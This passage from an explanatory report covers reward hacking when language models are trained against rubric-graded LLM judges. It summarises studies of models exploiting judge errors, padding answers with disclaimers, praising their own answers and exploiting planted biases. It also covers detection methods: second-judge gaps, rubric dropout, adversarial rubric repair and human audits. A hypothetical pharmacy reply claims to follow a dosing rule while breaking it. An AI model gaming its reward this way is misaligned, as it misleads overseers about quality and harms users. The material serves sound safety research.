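| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise may overstate the problem, because as real progress slows, fewer criteria are newly met and the judge's random errors make up more of the new credits. HealthBench scores are more direct evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it reached 31.6% at step 450.

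A language model sorted the 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, it treated something the response only implied as stated, and in 29% it accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion asked for. The pharmacy's judge might make the first mistake by accepting three rows as "the whole dosing table", and the third by accepting "pharmacists know about doses" as an offer to contact one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, so a stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

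A response can also earn credit by claiming to be good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained models that said their own answers were correct, sometimes receiving high scores from the judge. The scores fell when the researchers regraded 3,082 suspicious responses with a prompt that gave no credit for such claims and required the judge to quote supporting text. In the pharmacy example, such a response would be "I can't recommend a dose, but the 30 kg row says 10 ml," which claims to follow the rule and then breaks it.

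### Leaving out what matters

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on 500 medical questions, using the model trained with the stronger judge. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

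The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that ask for something to be absent, such as errors or invented details, carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A longer answer has more chances to mention the right things and loses almost nothing for mistakes or padding. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The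 share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric.

Safety disclaimers gained the most of any type of criterion, from 25.6% met to 60.4%. Suppose the pharmacy adds a criterion worth 2 points for advising the parent to consult a doctor, which brings the total weight to 12. A polite reply that quotes the dosing table now scores 8/12 (0.67) without the advice and 10/12 (0.83) with it, so the assistant will learn to add the advice whether or not the parent needs it. If the rubric also rewards warnings about allergies, storage and other medicines, the assistant will learn to add those too, until the parent has to search for the table in a reply that breaks no rule and that the judge has scored correctly.

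The pharmacy could award the points only when the question calls for a doctor, and add a criterion that the reply contains nothing the parent doesn't need. Penalizing length is riskier. A length penalty kept research plans short in the study by Goel and colleagues, but in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) one left quality, as rated by a judge, lower than no correction did.

The figure of 78.4% needs some caution. The judges working without the rubric still had a prompt that defined five qualities, told them to mark down padding, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. People might mind the extra length less than these judges did. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics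 can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the judges who gave the ratings never saw them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in medical consultations. When judges from two model families compared the answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

### Planting a bias to see when exploitation begins

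In ordinary training nobody knows which biases a judge has, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solve this by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, scores each answer with a normal rubric judge and adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as praise for the answer itself. The trained model, Qwen3-4B, receives only the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately. They date the start of exploitation to the step when two measures have both passed set thresholds: the gap between the total and the normal score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

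The model exploited the planted bias in six of eight runs. VerInstruct is a set of instruction-following tasks.

| What earned the bonus | Training questions | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
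| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value below 1 means the feature appeared less often in good answers than in bad ones. The model took longer to exploit features with low ratios, probably because training for good answers initially discouraged them. By this reasoning, the pharmacy's assistant would pick up disclaimers early, since careful replies often contain them.

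Self-praise was the last bias to take hold on both sets of questions, and it did the most damage on both. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A 300-step trial run would have missed this. The two runs without exploitation are only partly reassuring, because Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

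They also built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones, and estimates when exploitation began. It found all six cases, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained exploitation, these results don't measure false alarms. The agent also doesn't repair anything it finds.

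### Watching the gap between two judges

A developer who doesn't know the training judge's biases can compare its grades with those of a stronger judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, each model answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training response.

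For the largest model on medical questions, both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap between the two judges' scores means little by itself, since one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The pharmacy could run both judges on the same held-out customer questions every 20 steps. If the stronger judge's score falls for several checks in a row, it could stop training and go back to the version from before the fall.

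This test works best when the problem is the training judge rather than the rubric. If both judges apply the same incomplete rubric, they can keep agreeing as the answers get worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the stronger training judge, its score and the panel's stayed close, yet the panel preferred the original model's answers once it no longer had the rubric. The second judge should therefore also compare replies from before and after training without seeing the rubric. Bansal and colleagues similarly rescored their trained system's answers with two judges that never saw the training rubric. The second judge should also come from a different model family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the training judge detected the decline but understated it.

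Two other signals need no second judge. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of a rubric score fall while the total rises, so a developer should plot each criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues have the trained model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But it can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover, and it kept improving in the run where the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

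### Hiding some of the criteria

To counter this exploitation, Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. The judge grades all responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

The table shows Claude's average score for the largest model between steps 400 and 600, with the highest score at any step in brackets.

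| Criteria hidden | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 (31.2) | 50.4 (67.5) |
| About 30% | 29.2 (30.9) | 56.8 (69.4) |
| About 50% | 30.1 (31.5) | 57.4 (69.8) |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. Stopping in time was worth more. The ordinary model at its peak scored 67.5, ten points above the late average of the best model with hidden criteria. (Picking the highest of many noisy scores flatters the peak a little, but not by ten points.)

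The medical gains may be partly luck, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The largest gain, 3.0 points, was for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 23.2 to 26.2 with half the criteria hidden. In a repeat of that run, the model scored 23.1.

The method suits long rubrics such as these, which had about 30 criteria each. The pharmacy's rubric has only four, and the method always keeps at least three, so it could drop at most one. The compliance criterion would also have to be exempt from dropping, or some training steps would reward violations. Yang and colleagues mention such exemptions but didn't test them.

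### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding and fixing loopholes in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but is bad in some way. If the usual judge gives it full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that it preserves the other valid criteria. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

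On pairs of responses where the better one was known, a judge picked it 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, 74.0% with the best rival method's rubrics, and 70.1% with rubrics a model had written in one go. The repairs barely lengthened the rubrics. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a response, accuracy was 71.7%. Concrete bad examples evidently improve a written rubric more than asking a model to criticize it.

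RubricArmor also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training, but some of its leads were tiny. On one test that adjusts for length, Qwen3-4B's win rate was 42.4% after training with RubricArmor's rubrics and 42.2% with the best rival's. RubricArmor still led in the tests that adjust for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The researchers didn't report a falling score or a growing gap between judges during training, so they can't say how much exploitation remained.

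The quality judge's own mistakes can also enter the rubric. In Han and Kim's study, models that repaired rubrics without human labels also failed to bring judges into closer agreement with people. Instead, a model could write twenty replies that pass the rubric but look suspicious, and a pharmacist could decide which of them really break the policy.

Using several judges is a less dependable remedy. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that the average of several judges' scores was no better as a reward than the best individual judge's score. Giving more weight to confident judges, and skipping responses on which the judges disagreed, did beat every individual judge on both of their benchmarks. But skipping disagreements can't catch a mistake that all the judges make. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using a group of judges from different model families led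 to lower rated quality than training without any correction.

### Whether judges calibrated on examples fare better

Reward models trained on human comparisons have the same problem, under the older name of over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on its choices. As they optimized outputs for a small model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more data reduce the effect.

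Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how much more data helps. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ measures how far training may move the model from its original behaviour, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once the amount of data limits the gain, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the possible gain by only about 15%, ignoring constants. Letting the model drift further without more data adds no gain and risks over-optimization. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, though a version without the square root fitted nearly as well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model made all the comparisons, and the researchers reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a model on the reward.

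All those comparisons were of the original model's responses. New comparisons of the trained model's responses may be more useful, because they cover the outputs that training has made common. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of feedback and retraining. Over-optimization decreased with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained.

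None of these studies trains the same model separately against a rubric and against graded examples to measure which judge it exploits more, but there are reasons to expect the two judges to fail differently. People who compare two replies can react to padding or a misleading tone that nobody thought to put in a rubric, and a reward model can learn these reactions from their choices. Developers can plot and rewrite a rubric's criteria separately, whereas a reward model's single score doesn't show which feature the trained model is exploiting. Xia and colleagues combined the two by using an overall preference signal to find qualities that the rubric had missed. This generally gave better responses than training on a single reward or a simple combination of rewards.

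There is also no direct test of putting graded examples in a training judge's prompt. In the pharmacy case, an example reply that hints at a dose, graded "violates", would probably help the judge catch similar hints. The assistant could still learn wording that resembles none of the examples.

### Fresh human grading

The most direct check for either format is to have people grade what the trained model now writes. Old graded transcripts can't replace this, because they contain few of the replies that training has made common. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts, but their comparison has this weakness because it used answers from GPT-4 models, not from the model they trained. *Rubric Dropout* also uses a language model as its stronger judge, so an error that it shares with the training judge would go unnoticed.

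The best human evidence here comes from Goel and colleagues' study, in which experts compared research plans. The comparison confirmed an improvement but also revealed a loss of feasibility that the training judge had not penalized.

The pharmacists should concentrate on replies that the judge passed, since any reply that successfully exploits the judge will be among them. In the original sample, the judge passed 176 transcripts, of which 6 (3.4%) were violations. Suppose that, after training, the pharmacists grade 100 passed replies to new questions and find 12 violations. The 95% interval for the violation rate is 7% to 20%, so the judge's passes have very probably become less reliable. To catch problems that the policy doesn't cover, such as too many disclaimers, the pharmacists should also compare replies from before and after training to the same questions, without knowing which is which.

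Checking during training is better than checking only at the end, because the pharmacy can stop or repair the judge before the exploit spreads. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* offers some support for frequent checks. With the expected penalty held equal, frequent audits with small penalties raised quality, while rare audits with large penalties hardly changed it. However, a judge model rated the quality, and frequent audits require more grading, so the result doesn't show how best to divide a fixed number of pharmacists' hours.

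The pharmacists can use what they find to improve either format. If they catch the assistant hinting at a row of the table, they can add a sentence about hints to the rubric or add the reply to the graded examples. They then need new replies for the next check.
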